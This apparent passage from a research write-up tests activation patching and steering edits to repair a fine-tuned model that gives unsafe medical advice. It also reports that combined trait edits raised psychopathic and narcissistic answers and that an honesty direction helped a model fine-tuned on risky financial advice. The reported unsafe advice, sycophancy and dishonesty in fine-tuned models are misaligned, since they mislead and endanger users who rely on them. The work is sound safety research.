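The last step avoids much of the trouble with single-component scores because it measures each unit's effect given the units already chosen. It could still miss two units that help only as a pair. The first step is harder to justify, because the researcher later found that the amount of change in a unit's weights was almost unrelated to its effect on behavior (rank correlation −0.17). The search may therefore have discarded useful units at the start.

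The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A judge model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without being given the method that had produced each one.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
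| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The direction was the average difference between the two models' activations. Removing it helped, but half of the answers were still unsafe. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100% with every method.

These two edits differ in more than breadth. The copied activations depend on the prompt, so they carry information about each question, while removing a direction does the same thing every time. Each copied head should also bring the run closer to the original model's, which is known to work. The result supports copying a well-chosen set of heads when a good version of the model is available, but it doesn't show that adding more steering vectors would work equally well.

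As a control, the researcher copied 17 random units. On the medical multiple-choice questions, the chosen heads raised the safe answer's lead over the unsafe one by 8.0 logits, and the random units raised it by 1.5. But the chosen heads also raised the correct answer's lead on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the medical gain may have been a general push toward correct answers.

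The multiple-choice score was badly misleading in another test. The researcher added the direction to the original model, at half the length of a typical activation, to see whether it was enough to cause the bad advice. The safe answer's lead fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of equal length lowered it only to 19.9. By that measure, the direction had fully reproduced the bad behavior.

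The written answers didn't match the multiple-choice score. With the real direction, 9 of 15 answers were still safe and only 2 were unsafe. With the random direction, 12 were safe and 1 was unsafe. The real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one, so much of the harm came from disturbing the model at all. The safety instruction also had a better multiple-choice score than the three examples, although the examples produced more than twice as many safe written answers.

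When the researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B, it at first seemed to fail. It stopped after 5 units because the limit on the science score, tuned for Qwen, was too strict for Llama. With a looser limit, the search found 14 units, and the number of safe answers to 30 questions rose from 3 to 19, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

### Choosing and testing a dose

These cases suggest, first, that anyone using internal edits for safety should publish results for every strength tested, including those that fail. Phi-3 Mini looks reasonably safe at a clamp of 10 until one sees the result at 12. If the effective strength of an edit varied by 20% between prompts, a clamp of 10 would act like anything from 8 to 12, which covers most of the distance between no visible effect and losing over half of the model's math accuracy. A slightly weaker setting in the middle of a wide range with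 stable results is a better choice than the best setting in a narrow range.

Researchers who compare edits to different numbers of components should also hold the total size of the edit fixed. With patching, that requires random control sets that move the activations as far as the chosen components do. The 17 random units in the repair experiment matched the chosen heads in number, but patching them may not have moved the activations the same distance.

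Multiple-choice tests, perplexity and internal readings are quick ways to discard bad settings, but the final judgment should rest on the kind of text users will see, including long conversations if the model will have them. The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. One unsafe answer in 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 15%, which would be far too high for medical advice.

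Developers who plan to run several edits at once need to test them together. The researcher who repaired the medical model also removed units linked to sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness from an ordinary chat model. Removing the units for one trait did not affect the other two. Removing a joint set of 17 units for all three raised the share of psychopathic answers from 9% to 35% and the share of narcissistic answers from 20% to 36%.

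Each question had two options, so a damaged model that guessed would drift toward 50% on every trait. The three targeted traits also moved toward 50%, from 95–99% to 74–87%. General damage may therefore explain some of the change, although accuracy on the control questions fell by only 7 points. Whatever the cause, testing one trait at a time would have missed the change.

Testing every combination of edits quickly becomes impractical, since five edits can form 31 sets. But developers can test the full set and then leave out one edit at a time, which takes six tests and often identifies the edit that causes the problem.

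Finally, developers should retune the intervention settings for each model and each language. The best number of layers for capping differed between Qwen and Llama, and the clamp values for refusal differed between Phi-3 and Llama. After a model update, a developer may be able to keep the same direction and search again only for the strength, layers and threshold. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, an honesty direction from the original Llama 3.3 70B still worked on a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, raising that version's MASK score from 46% to between 75% and 79%.
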